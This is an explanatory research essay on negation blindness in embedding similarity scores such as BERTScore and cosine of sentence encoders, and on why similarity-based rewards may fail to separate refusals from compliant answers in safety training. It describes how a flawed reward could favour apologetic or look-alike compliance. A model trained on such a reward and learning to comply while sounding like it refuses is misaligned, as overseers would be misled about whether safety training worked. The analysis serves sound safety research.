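# Negation and polarity blindness in embedding similarity, and what it means for rewards that train refusals

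## Similarity scores, negation and refusals: the background

Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a formula compares the lists. Search engines use embedding similarity to find documents, researchers use it to grade translations and summaries, and some developers now use it to reward language models during training. It is known to handle negation poorly. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" share a topic and nearly all their words, and many scorers rate such pairs as almost identical. This could matter for safety training, which teaches models to refuse certain requests. A refusal can share most of its words with an answer that does what the user asked, and a reward that gives the two about the same score may do little to teach the model the difference.

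### Four answers to one request

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and suppose the developer wants the model to decline. (The request is harmless and stands in for ones that are not.) The model might give any of these answers:

| Name | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't explain how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key." |
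| Look-alike compliance | "Sure, I can explain how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key: push down the lock bar behind the top drawer." |
| Reworded refusal | "No, that request is one I must decline. Please call a locksmith." |
| Apologetic compliance | "I'm sorry, I know I shouldn't explain how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, but push down the lock bar behind the top drawer." |

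The reference refusal has sixteen words. Twelve of them recur in the look-alike compliance and fifteen in the apologetic compliance, but only two ("I" and "a") recur in the reworded refusal, the only one of the three texts that also declines the request.

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, and compliance is an answer that fulfils it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 16 language models refuse, makes the same distinction. It labels each response by whether it delivers what the user requested, regardless of whether it claims to refuse or comply, and has a middle label for partial compliance. A response that apologises but still fulfils the request therefore counts as compliance. People can apply this rule reliably. Two annotators independently labelled 100 responses and agreed on every one.

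Real refusals vary more than the two in the table. Across 200 harmful prompts, 90% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected were explicit, with a phrase such as "I can't help with that", and the rest left the reader to infer the refusal. About 39% also offered a safer alternative, so a refusal can be long and stay on topic. The share of refusals containing an apology fell from more than 90% in OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 to between 0 and 4% in models from early 2026. A scorer that relied on "I'm sorry" would be matching a phrase that the newer models rarely use when refusing, and it would also favour the apologetic compliance.

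### From texts to numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, or to a single token (a word or a piece of one), so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one pictures each list as an arrow:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Length drops out.

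Embedding models learn mostly from pairs of texts. The standard method, described in the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), takes an anchor text, a matching text and a batch of non-matching ones, then adjusts the model to place the anchor close to its match and far from the others. Many of the pairs come from the web, such as a page's title and its body, or a question and its answer. These pairs mainly teach the model which texts have related topics. The reference refusal and the look-alike compliance would both fit the title "Opening a locked filing cabinet", and nothing in such a pair pushes them apart. Even names for different things can have a high embedding similarity. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles".

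A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one embedding, often by averaging the vectors of its tokens. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapts the language model BERT into a sentence encoder to make comparisons faster. BERT compared two sentences by processing them together, and finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way took about 65 hours. With one stored embedding per sentence, the search took about five seconds. But the encoder processes each text alone, so it must embed the compliant response that looks like a refusal without access to the refusal it will be compared with.

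*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares tokens instead. It matches each token of one text to its closest token in the other by cosine similarity, and averages these similarities in both directions. The embeddings are contextual, so the vector for "open" depends on the sentence around it. A "can't" near the start of a sentence may therefore affect the vectors of the tokens that follow, though the size of this effect has to be measured.

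Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues asked people to read photo captions and write new ones. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", they might write "There are animals outdoors", which must be true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch", which must be false. This produced about 570,000 labelled pairs. Because contradiction is one of the labels, a model trained on this task is the obvious thing to try where cosine similarity fails.

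### Similarity as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, some procedure assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version for language models, in which the model gives one answer to each question, receives one reward for it, and is trained to maximize the average reward. The designer has to decide how to compute that reward.

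A similarity reward takes it from a comparison. The developer keeps a reference answer y* for each prompt, and an answer y earns

r(y) = cos(f(y), f(y*))

where f is a sentence encoder that stays fixed during training. In the filing-cabinet case y* is the reference refusal. BERTScore can replace the cosine, and *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it in just this way, scoring a character's answer against a reference.

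Embedding similarity has practical advantages as a reward. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained small GPT-2 models to approach the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, using the cosine similarity between the two outputs as the reward. The method needs no human labels and no separately trained reward model. In comparison runs that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the reward mostly stayed near zero because the small models almost never produced the exact answer. The cosine reward gave partial credit for near misses, and the average reward rose on all five tasks. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, point out that using a large language model as the judge is expensive when training requires scoring several answers to every prompt. They also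 warn that BERTScore and simple word-overlap measures often give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse answers.

Another argument for a cosine reward is that any wording with the right meaning ought to count, whereas ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to copy the reference word for word. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave this reason for using one to teach a model Tibetan in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. By the same reasoning, a reworded refusal should earn nearly full marks, but that depends on the encoder, and encoders have gaps. The encoder in the Tibetan work was multilingual, so an answer in a mixture of languages could still score well, and the researchers had to add a separate rule that checked the script. Plashchinsky concedes that a reward of this kind inherits the blind spots of its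 embedding model and that any safety use would need further auditing.

### Close scores, wrong order, missing information

The complaint that embeddings "cannot handle negation" combines three separate claims. The first, closeness, is that a text and its reversal (a text in similar words that says the opposite) get nearly the same score. The second, wrong order, is that the reversal scores higher than a restatement, which says the same thing in different words. The third, missing information, is that embeddings contain no information about polarity. Polarity is whether a text affirms or denies something or, for an answer to a request, whether it grants or declines the request.

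*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) notes that texts on one subject typically have cosines within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when their sentiments are opposite. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a software check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it if the cosine falls below 0.60. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients, rewritten as an instruction to administer it, scored 0.9608, so the check did not flag it. This is a serious problem for a check with a fixed cutoff, but it doesn't show whether a faithful rewording of the same instruction would have scored higher.

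Invented scores for the four answers make the difference plain. Each number is a similarity to the reference refusal.

| Answer | Narrow scorer | Inverted scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference refusal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded refusal | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Look-alike compliance | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Apologetic compliance | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The margin is the score of the text that should win minus the score of the text that should lose. For the reworded refusal against the look-alike compliance, the narrow scorer has a margin of 0.02. The scores are close, but both refusals still rank above both compliant answers. The inverted scorer has a margin of −0.11, so its scores are further apart but in the wrong order. Close scores and wrongly ordered scores are different problems. Noise can obscure a small positive margin, but on average the margin still pushes training in the right direction, whereas a negative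 margin pushes it in the wrong direction even when measured precisely.

How close two scores are also depends partly on the scale. "BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" reports that the metric's raw scores fill only a narrow range, and proposes a rescaling that subtracts a baseline b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divides by 1 − b. With a baseline of 0.80, the narrow scorer's 0.93 and 0.91 become 0.65 and 0.55. The margin grows from 0.02 to 0.10, but the scorer is no better. Any such rescaling keeps the order the same, which is one reason to give evidence about order more weight than evidence about raw gaps.

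Encoders can score a negated sentence as more similar to the original than a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a restatement ("Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity") and a negated version. Eight of nine encoders placed the negated version closer to the original, and one of these scored it 0.94 and the restatement 0.82. The ninth encoder scored both 0.95. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often encoders make this error.

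Neither close similarity scores nor a wrong ranking can establish the much stronger claim that embeddings lack information about polarity. For example, suppose an embedding has just three numbers, for topic, polarity and style of wording. The reference refusal is (10, 1, 0), a look-alike compliance is (10, −1, 0) and a reworded refusal is (10, 1, 4). The cosine between the reference and the look-alike compliance is 99/101, or 0.98, while the cosine between the reference and the reworded refusal is only 0.93. The compliance wrongly ranks closer to the reference, even though the second number separates refusals from compliance perfectly, because the topic and style numbers outweigh it in the cosine.

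Something like this may be true of real encoders. Reimers and Gurevych trained theirs on NLI pairs through a classifier that received both embeddings and the difference between them. Such a classifier can detect a contradiction from a few coordinates while the cosine stays high. Cao found that giving more weight to some coordinates, without changing the encoder, made it better at ranking a restatement above a negation. That would be hard to explain if the vectors held no polarity information. This matters in practice because a developer can try to extract the information if it is there, but otherwise needs a different encoder.

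### Declining a request and negating a statement

Most of the evidence on polarity concerns the word "not" in statements of fact, but a refusal is a different kind of utterance. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985), Searle and Vanderveken separate what a speaker does with an utterance (its force, such as promising or ordering) from its content. Negation can apply to either. "I promise not to come" is a promise with negative content, while "I do not promise to come" withholds the promise. They analyze a refusal as the second kind of negation, the explicit withholding of an acceptance. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) reflects the same distinction in NLI data, labeling "She promised not to help him" as neutral to "She didn't promise to help him" because either can be true without the other.

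Refusing and denying are still related. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* treats refusing a proposal as the counterpart, in the domain of action, of denying an assertion. Explicit refusals also rely on negation, in phrases such as "I can't" and "I won't". If a scorer's output barely changes when "not" is added, it will probably barely change between "I can explain" and "I can't explain", which is most of the difference between the openings of the look-alike compliance and the reference refusal.

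The inference is weaker for texts that are not such pairs. The reworded refusal contains no "not", and a compliant answer may contain several ("do not force the drawer"). In the reference refusal, "can't" negates the explaining, not any statement about the cabinet. Real compliant answers also tend to include steps, quantities and tools, and may run to several paragraphs, so they differ from refusals by more than one word. These differences could make it easier to tell a refusal from compliance than to tell a sentence from its negation. The apologetic compliance is a harder case because it contains both the wording of a refusal and the steps.

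## What the formulas predict when one word reverses the meaning

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves every other word in place. The resulting drop in similarity score depends on the vectors a model produces and the formula that combines them. We can work out the formula's effect with simple arithmetic.

### BERTScore token by token

BERTScore has three versions, which are recall, precision and F1, which combines the two. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the reference x has |x| tokens and the candidate y has |y| tokens. Every token vector has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine. Recall finds the most similar candidate token for each reference token and averages those similarities. Precision does the same for each candidate token, matching it to the most similar reference token.

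R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the candidate repeats all 8 tokens of the reference and adds "not". The cosines here are assumed, not measured. Each repeated token matches its original at 0.95, a little below 1 because the surrounding sentence has changed, and the best match for "not" is 0.60. Recall is 0.95 because it averages only over the reference tokens, each of which matches its copy. Precision is (8 × 0.95 + 0.60)/9, or 0.911, and F1 is 0.930. A restatement that uses different words to mean much the same thing, with every token matching at 0.85, scores 0.85 on all three measures. The reversed sentence therefore has an F1 0.08 higher than the restatement.

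Replacing a word lowers the score more than adding one does, because the poor match enters both averages. If "can't" becomes "can", with seven tokens matching at 0.95 and one at 0.60, F1 drops to 0.906, which is still well above the restatement's score.

The penalty also shrinks as the text grows. With n tokens in the reference, an added "not" lowers precision by 0.35/(n + 1) and F1 by roughly half of that. F1 falls by 0.020 at 8 tokens and by less than 0.002 at 100. In long texts the penalty can also nearly disappear for another reason, which is that BERTScore allows several tokens to match the same reference token. If the reference already contains a "not" (as in "do not force the drawer"), the added "not" can match it closely.

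Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. Each word's weight is −log of the fraction of reference texts that contain it, and the weighted score is a weighted average of the same best matches. This could backfire for refusals. If 900 of 1,000 reference refusals contain "can't" and 10 contain "cabinet", then, ignoring a small smoothing term, "can't" gets a weight of about 0.11 and "cabinet" about 4.6, so the word that makes the text a refusal counts about a fortieth as much as "cabinet".

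The other option is the baseline rescaling, (score − b)/(1 − b), which doesn't change the ranking but helps to check the assumed numbers. CERN's copy of *bert-score 0.3.13*, the metric's software package, includes an example with the model RoBERTa-large in which rescaling turns a precision of 0.957 into 0.747. That implies a baseline b of about 0.83, the average for random sentence pairs. With this model, a restatement at 0.85 would barely beat an unrelated sentence, so 0.85 is probably too low. The 0.60 assumed for "not" is probably too low as well. If "not" matched at 0.83, it would lower F1 by only 0.007. Both corrections raise scores, and we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which text would score higher.

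The same method gives a rough prediction for the filing-cabinet answers if we assume that each word is one token, that a word also found in the reference refusal matches at 0.95, and that any other word matches at 0.60. The look-alike compliance then scores 0.837 against the reference refusal, the apologetic compliance 0.878, and the reworded refusal 0.651. The last score is surely too low, since a good model should place "decline" fairly close to "can't". For the reworded refusal to score higher than the look-alike compliance, its new words would have to match at about 0.82 on average. To score higher than the apologetic compliance, it would need an average of about 0.87.

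The look-alike compliance loses precision mostly because of its instructions, which supply seven of its nine unmatched words. Longer instructions would lower its precision further. A refusal that suggested alternatives would lose precision in the same way, so the penalty is for extra material and has little to do with whether the answer complies.

These calculations fix the similarity of the shared tokens at 0.95, but contextual encoding can change it. If "not" altered the vectors of the surrounding words enough, the shared tokens would match less well, and the drop in score would not depend on a single token. In the 8-token example, the shared tokens' similarity would have to fall to about 0.865 before the reversal scored as low as the restatement.

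Context can also have the opposite effect, by making the vector for "not" more like those of its neighbours. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared token vectors within 1,000 English sentences. In all four models they studied, the average of a sentence's token vectors was very close to the vector of a randomly chosen token from that sentence. They conclude that tokens carry much information about the rest of their sentence. If the vector for "not" carries the content of its sentence, it will have a closer match in the other text, which makes the penalty smaller.

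### Encoders that average token vectors

Many sentence encoders average their token vectors h₁ to h_T and scale the result to length 1. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write this as

f(x) = h̄ / ‖h̄‖, where h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

Let m be the average of the n token vectors in the original sentence, and v the vector of an added "not". The new average points in the direction of nm + v. If v is at right angles to m and k times as long, the cosine between the two sentences is

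n / √(n² + k²)

The table uses k = 2, which is also an assumption, and leaves the other token vectors unchanged. Its BERTScore column uses the values from the example above.

| Tokens in the original | BERTScore F1 after adding "not" | Cosine of averaged vectors after adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| 16 | 0.940 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.948 | 0.9998 |

Doubling the length roughly halves the penalty in BERTScore. It cuts the penalty to about a quarter in the averaging encoder, because a small perpendicular change to a vector barely lowers its cosine similarity with the original.

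Contextual encoding matters even more here. If "not" shifts every token vector in a common direction, the average shifts by the same amount however long the text is. Distant words probably shift less than near ones, so real encoders should fall between full dilution and none.

An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) fits that expectation. The paper uses SONAR, a sentence encoder, to embed a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The negation's drop of 0.02 is about twenty times what the averaging formula predicts at that length, so context seems to have contributed. Even so, the harmless edit lowered the cosine more than the negation did. This is only one sentence, and without a shorter version to compare, we can't tell how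 much of the insensitivity is due to length.

### Cosine as a polarity part plus everything else

Counting tokens explains why a reversal loses little similarity. Whether a restatement loses more is easier to study with a model of the whole embedding. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) provide such a model for opinions on political questions and also test it on real encoders. They split each embedding into two components at right angles, one for the writer's stance and values and one for style and wording, which they call nuisance. The cosine is then the sum of a stance term and a nuisance term, weighted equally.

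The same split works for polarity. Write p for the polarity part of a unit-length embedding and t for the rest, which covers topic and wording. Then

cos(x, y) = p(x) · p(y) + t(x) · t(y)

This much is true of any encoder, whichever directions one assigns to polarity. The predictions need further assumptions. Let p hold a share a of the squared length in every text, so that t holds 1 − a. Let a reversal in otherwise identical wording flip p to −p and leave t as it was. Let a restatement keep p, while its t has a cosine of r with the original's. Then

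reversal: −a + (1 − a) = 1 − 2a

restatement: a + (1 − a)r

With a = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the reversal scores 0.90 and the restatement 0.81. The restatement comes out ahead only if

2a > (1 − a)(1 − r)

The left side is how much the reversal loses by having the wrong polarity, and the right side is how much the restatement loses by using different words. For a = 0.05, r must exceed about 0.895.

| Polarity share a | Reversal | Restatement at r = 0.8 | r needed for the right order |
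|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.895 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In this model, a reversal's similarity to the original depends only on a, but whether it ranks above or below a rewording also depends on r. An encoder with a = 0.05 could give a reversal a similarity of 0.90 and still rank it correctly below a light rewording with r = 0.95, which would score about 0.95.

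Identical wording is also the worst case. If the reversal's topic and wording have a similarity of only q to the original's, the margin becomes 2a + (1 − a)(r − q). With a = 0.05, the order is wrong only when q exceeds r by more than about 0.105. A compliant answer with several paragraphs of instructions may have a low q, so even a small polarity share is enough to get the order right. A compliant answer that apologizes is more dangerous because the apology keeps q high.

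Blair and colleagues point out that ordinary data can hide the problem, since people who share a stance often use similar wording. Shared wording could also hide it in refusals, because cosine similarity may separate them from compliant answers mainly by a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that".

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) provides data for estimating *a*. It studied the text side of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that putting "not" before a concept moved the embedding by 31% of its length. In the two-part model, a reversal moves a unit vector by 2√*a*, which makes *a* about 0.024 and requires an *r* above 0.95. The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62, so "not" moved embeddings in a fairly consistent direction. These were very short phrases, and dilution would make the shift smaller in a full answer.

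Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured how much of the variance in embeddings of film-review sentences lay along the direction from negative to positive sentences. The share was between 2.4% and 6.7% in four encoders. These figures are for sentiment rather than negation, and they are shares of variance, whereas a is a share of squared length. Squared length includes the component that all the embeddings have in common, which variance leaves out. Where that component is large, the same direction holds a smaller share of the squared length, so a could be well below these figures.

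*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested the text embeddings of models that match recordings with descriptions. Changing a description's polarity reduced similarity only 30% as much as replacing one sound with another, on average across five versions of the model CLAP, and only 12% as much in a larger model, WAVE-7B. In both cases, the negated description was on average slightly closer to the affirmative one than to its own paraphrase, when the paraphrase should have been closer.

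*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives some support, from inside small language models, for treating polarity as a separate part of the vector. Subtracting the vectors of two nearly identical statements cancels their topic. In a set that mixed affirmative and negated statements, the main direction of the remaining differences had a cosine of 0.959 with a polarity direction found separately using labels. A sentence encoder may arrange its output differently from a language model's internal vectors.

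The cosine is a poor guide to what a classifier can extract from an embedding, because information that barely affects the cosine can still be present. Moghadasi trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of eleven encoders, and the best recovered sentiment with 91.3% accuracy. But across the encoders, the average cosine was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for pairs with the same sentiment than for pairs with opposite sentiments. Nastase and Merlo found a similar mismatch when they embedded the same sentences in two ways. In two of their models, the two embeddings were almost at right angles, but classifiers did about equally well with either on a large set of language tasks.

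### Why polarity might have so small a share

An old explanation is that models infer word meanings from context, and opposites occur in similar contexts. For example, "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" can appear in much the same places. Mohammad and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, tested whether opposites share contexts, using 1,358 pairs such as "agitation" and "calmness". For comparison, they paired one word from each pair with a synonym ("agitation" and "ferment") and with a random word of similar frequency. On a standard measure of how similar two words' contexts are, opposites averaged 0.064, synonyms 0.056 and random pairs 0.036. Opposites shared contexts at least as much as synonyms did, although scores varied widely within each group.

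Still, the confusion isn't inevitable. Mohammad and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read sentences with an adjective removed, and most did not mistake the missing word for its opposite. The contexts must have contained enough clues to tell the two apart. Training can use such clues if it also includes information about which words contrast. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) added this information to the training of word vectors. The resulting vectors distinguished opposites from synonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, significantly better than standard vectors.

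The effect apparently persists in newer architectures. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which builds a large graph of Turkish synonyms, cites later work that finds it in transformer embeddings. All of this evidence concerns word pairs like "hot" and "cold". The effect plausibly extends to whole sentences with and without "not", but these studies did not test that.

Another possible cause is the human ratings that researchers use to train and compare encoders. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) assembled the best-known collection, the STS Benchmark, from the English data of shared tasks on sentence similarity held between 2012 and 2017 (*SemEval-2017 Task 1*). Annotators rated sentence pairs from 0 to 5. The scale, divided by 5, is as follows:

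| Score | Relation between the sentences |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Same meaning |
| 0.8 | Mostly equivalent, with differences in unimportant details |
| 0.6 | Roughly equivalent, with important information different or missing |
| 0.4 | Not equivalent, but with some details in common |
| 0.2 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic |
| 0.0 | Completely dissimilar |

The similarity scale has no level for contradiction. Cao argues that it mainly measures topic and leaves out negation, and found that encoders scored negated pairs much like pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8. This criticism is only partly fair, because the scale's own example for 0.4 is "They flew out of the nest in groups" beside "They flew into the nest together", so annotators were supposed to give opposites lower scores. Cer and colleagues also distinguish similarity from relatedness, noting that "night" and "day" are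 highly related but not particularly similar.

Contradictory sentences get higher scores when people rate relatedness. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) had ten people rate the relatedness of each of about 10,000 sentence pairs from 1 to 5 and label whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other. Of the 712 contradictory pairs in the training half, 653 averaged 3 or more. In one pair, which averaged 3.6, the first sentence says that boys are playing outdoors while a man smiles nearby, and the second says that there are no boys playing and no man smiling.

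An encoder that reproduced these ratings would give reversals high scores but would usually still rank them below restatements. About 95% of the entailing pairs were rated between 4 and 5, while most contradictory pairs were rated between 3 and 4. The ratings can therefore explain why a reversal scores high much better than they can explain why it would outrank a restatement.

Benchmarks of this kind may also do harm less directly, by giving developers little reason to improve. Cer and colleagues included a baseline that only checks which words two sentences share. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.537, enough for 23rd place among the 44 systems that entered every track. A scorer can evidently do fairly well with almost no account of how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Neither study compared encoders trained with and without such ratings, so the causal claim is untested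 here.

Blair and colleagues and Moghadasi both favour the explanation that polarity blindness comes from training for search, which uses pairs of texts matched by topic. Moghadasi argues that "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" would be an almost ideal matching pair in such training because they differ by only one word.

Moghadasi partly tested this with Jina-v5-small, an encoder that can run in a retrieval mode or a classification mode. Switching to classification raised its score for ranking texts by sentiment from 63.2 to 73.8 out of 100. The average cosine gap between same-sentiment and opposite-sentiment pairs rose only from 0.039 to 0.043. Moghadasi takes this as a sign that the cause is the model's training, not how one queries it, but concedes that switching modes on one model can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

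Another of Moghadasi's results fits poorly with the explanation. If training rewards topic, texts on the same topic should be clearly more similar to each other than to texts on other topics. But in three encoders, the average cosine between news stories from the same category was only 0.02 to 0.08 higher than between stories from different categories. There were only four categories, so two stories in the same one may have had little in common. Still, a small average gap by itself is weak evidence that topic has displaced sentiment in the embeddings.

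Hoche and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the choice of training examples matters. They wanted to detect unreliable answers from a language model by checking whether several answers to the same question agree. A general-purpose encoder gave an average cosine of 0.91 to pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact. They therefore trained an encoder on groups of three answers to the same question, two correct and one wrong, so that it could not distinguish the answers by topic alone. Using this encoder in existing detection methods improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons.

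This result doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answers, because the new encoder also read the question alongside each answer, and several of the methods it improved had previously used entailment models to compare answers. The differences it learned were factual, such as "Madrid" in place of "Paris", so it is still unclear how much of the weakness with polarity comes from topical training.

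## One-word-change tests of BERTScore and sentence encoders

Researchers edit texts and measure how much the scores change, because arithmetic with assumed similarities can't show how real scorers behave. The cleanest edits produce a minimal pair, two texts that differ by one small change, such as an added "not".

Tests of this kind began soon after BERTScore appeared. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai and colleagues (2021) damaged texts in one respect at a time and found that existing metrics often didn't match human judgments. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) found that the metric detects wrong content words but is less sensitive to smaller errors, especially when the candidate resembles the reference in wording or style. Saadany and Orăsan (2021) studied translations that distort the sentiment of the original, and found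 that BERTScore was still about 0.85 with one critical error. Leung and colleagues (2022) used only 20 pairs, while DEMETR, a benchmark that Karpinska and colleagues released the same year, has about 31,000 examples covering 35 kinds of edit.

BERTScore gives high scores even to unrelated sentences, so a raw score of 0.85 means little until it is compared with the score of a correct text.

### Correct and contradicting answers

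In *MATCHA*, Li, Etoglu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a large scale. For each reference text, they scored one candidate that agrees with it and one that doesn't. One reference was "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption". BERTScore gave 82.0 out of 100 to "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth" and 77.2 to "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth". A sentence encoder gave them 81.0 and 77.2. Both scorers ranked the candidate that agrees with the reference higher, but by less than five points.

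The averages look much the same. Each cell in the table gives the average for agreeing candidates, followed by the average for contradicting or incorrect ones. SNLI is the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, and MultiNLI extends the task to other kinds of writing. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, Climate-Fever contains claims about the climate, and MedNLI contains sentences based on clinical notes. Word overlap is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the candidate and the reference share.

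| Test set | Word overlap | BERTScore | Sentence-encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 41.3 / 28.6 | 83.1 / 79.3 | 65.7 / 33.4 |
| MultiNLI | 45.3 / 34.7 | 84.1 / 80.6 | 71.6 / 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 / 38.9 | 83.8 / 81.3 | 70.8 / 63.1 |
| Climate-Fever | 26.8 / 23.1 | 78.9 / 77.7 | 60.6 / 55.7 |
| MedNLI | 14.2 / 11.7 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 46.1 / 40.5 |

BERTScore scores the agreeing candidate higher in every row, but always by less than four points. The gap on TruthfulQA is 2.5 points, or 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the margin of the "narrow scorer" in the filing-cabinet example. The gaps are small partly because BERTScore's scores fall in a narrow range. In a separate test on image captions, irrelevant captions still averaged 73.3, against 83.0 for correct ones. If a change of subject lowers the score by only ten points, a drop of three or four for a contradiction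 is less negligible than it looks.

Li and colleagues also used each metric as a classifier, calling a candidate correct if it scored above 50, the midpoint of the scale. They measured success by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. BERTScore got 33.3 out of 100 on all six of their main test sets, which is the result of calling every candidate correct. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, the label "correct" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. The label "incorrect" has an F1 of 0, and the average is 1/3. BERTScore failed because nearly all its scores lie above the midpoint. On TruthfulQA, a cutoff of 82 would have separated the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, but we can't tell from the macro-F1 at 50 how many individual answers it would have classified correctly.

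Even when correct candidates score higher on average, the incorrect one can win in individual pairs. Li and colleagues counted how often the correct candidate won by more than a given margin, and for BERTScore this share dropped quickly as the margin grew. They also calculated the Wasserstein distance between correct and incorrect candidates' scores, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other's. On TruthfulQA it was 2.51, the same as the gap between the averages. The two figures can agree only if, when each group is ranked by score, correct candidates score at least as high as incorrect ones at essentially every rank. A few extreme cases therefore don't explain the average gap, but an individual contradiction can still outscore its correct counterpart.

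The word-overlap column shows why this study is limited evidence about refusals. In every row, the correct candidate shares more words with the reference than the incorrect one does, so a scorer that only counted shared words would also get the average order right. With the filing-cabinet answers, the wording instead favours the look-alike compliance over the reworded refusal. Results on TruthfulQA or MultiNLI may therefore make a similarity score look safer than it would be on answers like those.

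In longer texts, the correct answer can lose even its small advantage. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, once from the true evidence and once from negated evidence, and scored both versions with BERTScore. Across six model set-ups, the conclusions from true evidence scored higher in one case, the same in one and lower in four. No difference exceeded 0.01, and the standard errors were about that large, so BERTScore did not reliably favour either version. Some models may have reached the right conclusion despite the negated evidence, in which case the test understates BERTScore's ability to tell right conclusions from wrong ones.

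People see much larger differences in meaning than BERTScore's scores reflect. In the MATCHA study, eight annotators rated the similarity in meaning of sentence pairs drawn from 600 examples. BERTScore's concordance with their ratings was 7.8 out of 100, the lowest of any metric tested. Concordance falls when two sets of scores differ in range or order, so the low figure is probably due in part to BERTScore giving high scores to correct and incorrect candidates alike.

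### A metric trained on contradictions

Li and colleagues also built their own metric, called MATCHA. It starts from the word vectors of the language model GPT-2, passes each token through a small network and averages the results into one vector per text. The score is the cosine between two such vectors. They trained it on about a million triplets, each with a reference, a correct candidate and an incorrect one, using the loss

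L = max(0, 1 + s_I − s_C)

where s_C and s_I are the cosines of the correct and incorrect candidates with the reference. The loss reaches zero only when the correct candidate leads by a full 1.0. Training therefore keeps pushing the two apart long after they are in the right order.

MATCHA separated correct candidates from contradictions as intended, with averages of 64.8 and −9.8 on MultiNLI. The midpoint cutoff gave a macro-F1 of 74.5 there, but MATCHA had been trained on MultiNLI's training examples. On TruthfulQA and MedNLI, which were not in its training data, macro-F1 fell to 61.1 and 59.5. Random guessing would score about 50. MATCHA is better than its competitors at this cutoff but still makes many mistakes on unfamiliar material.

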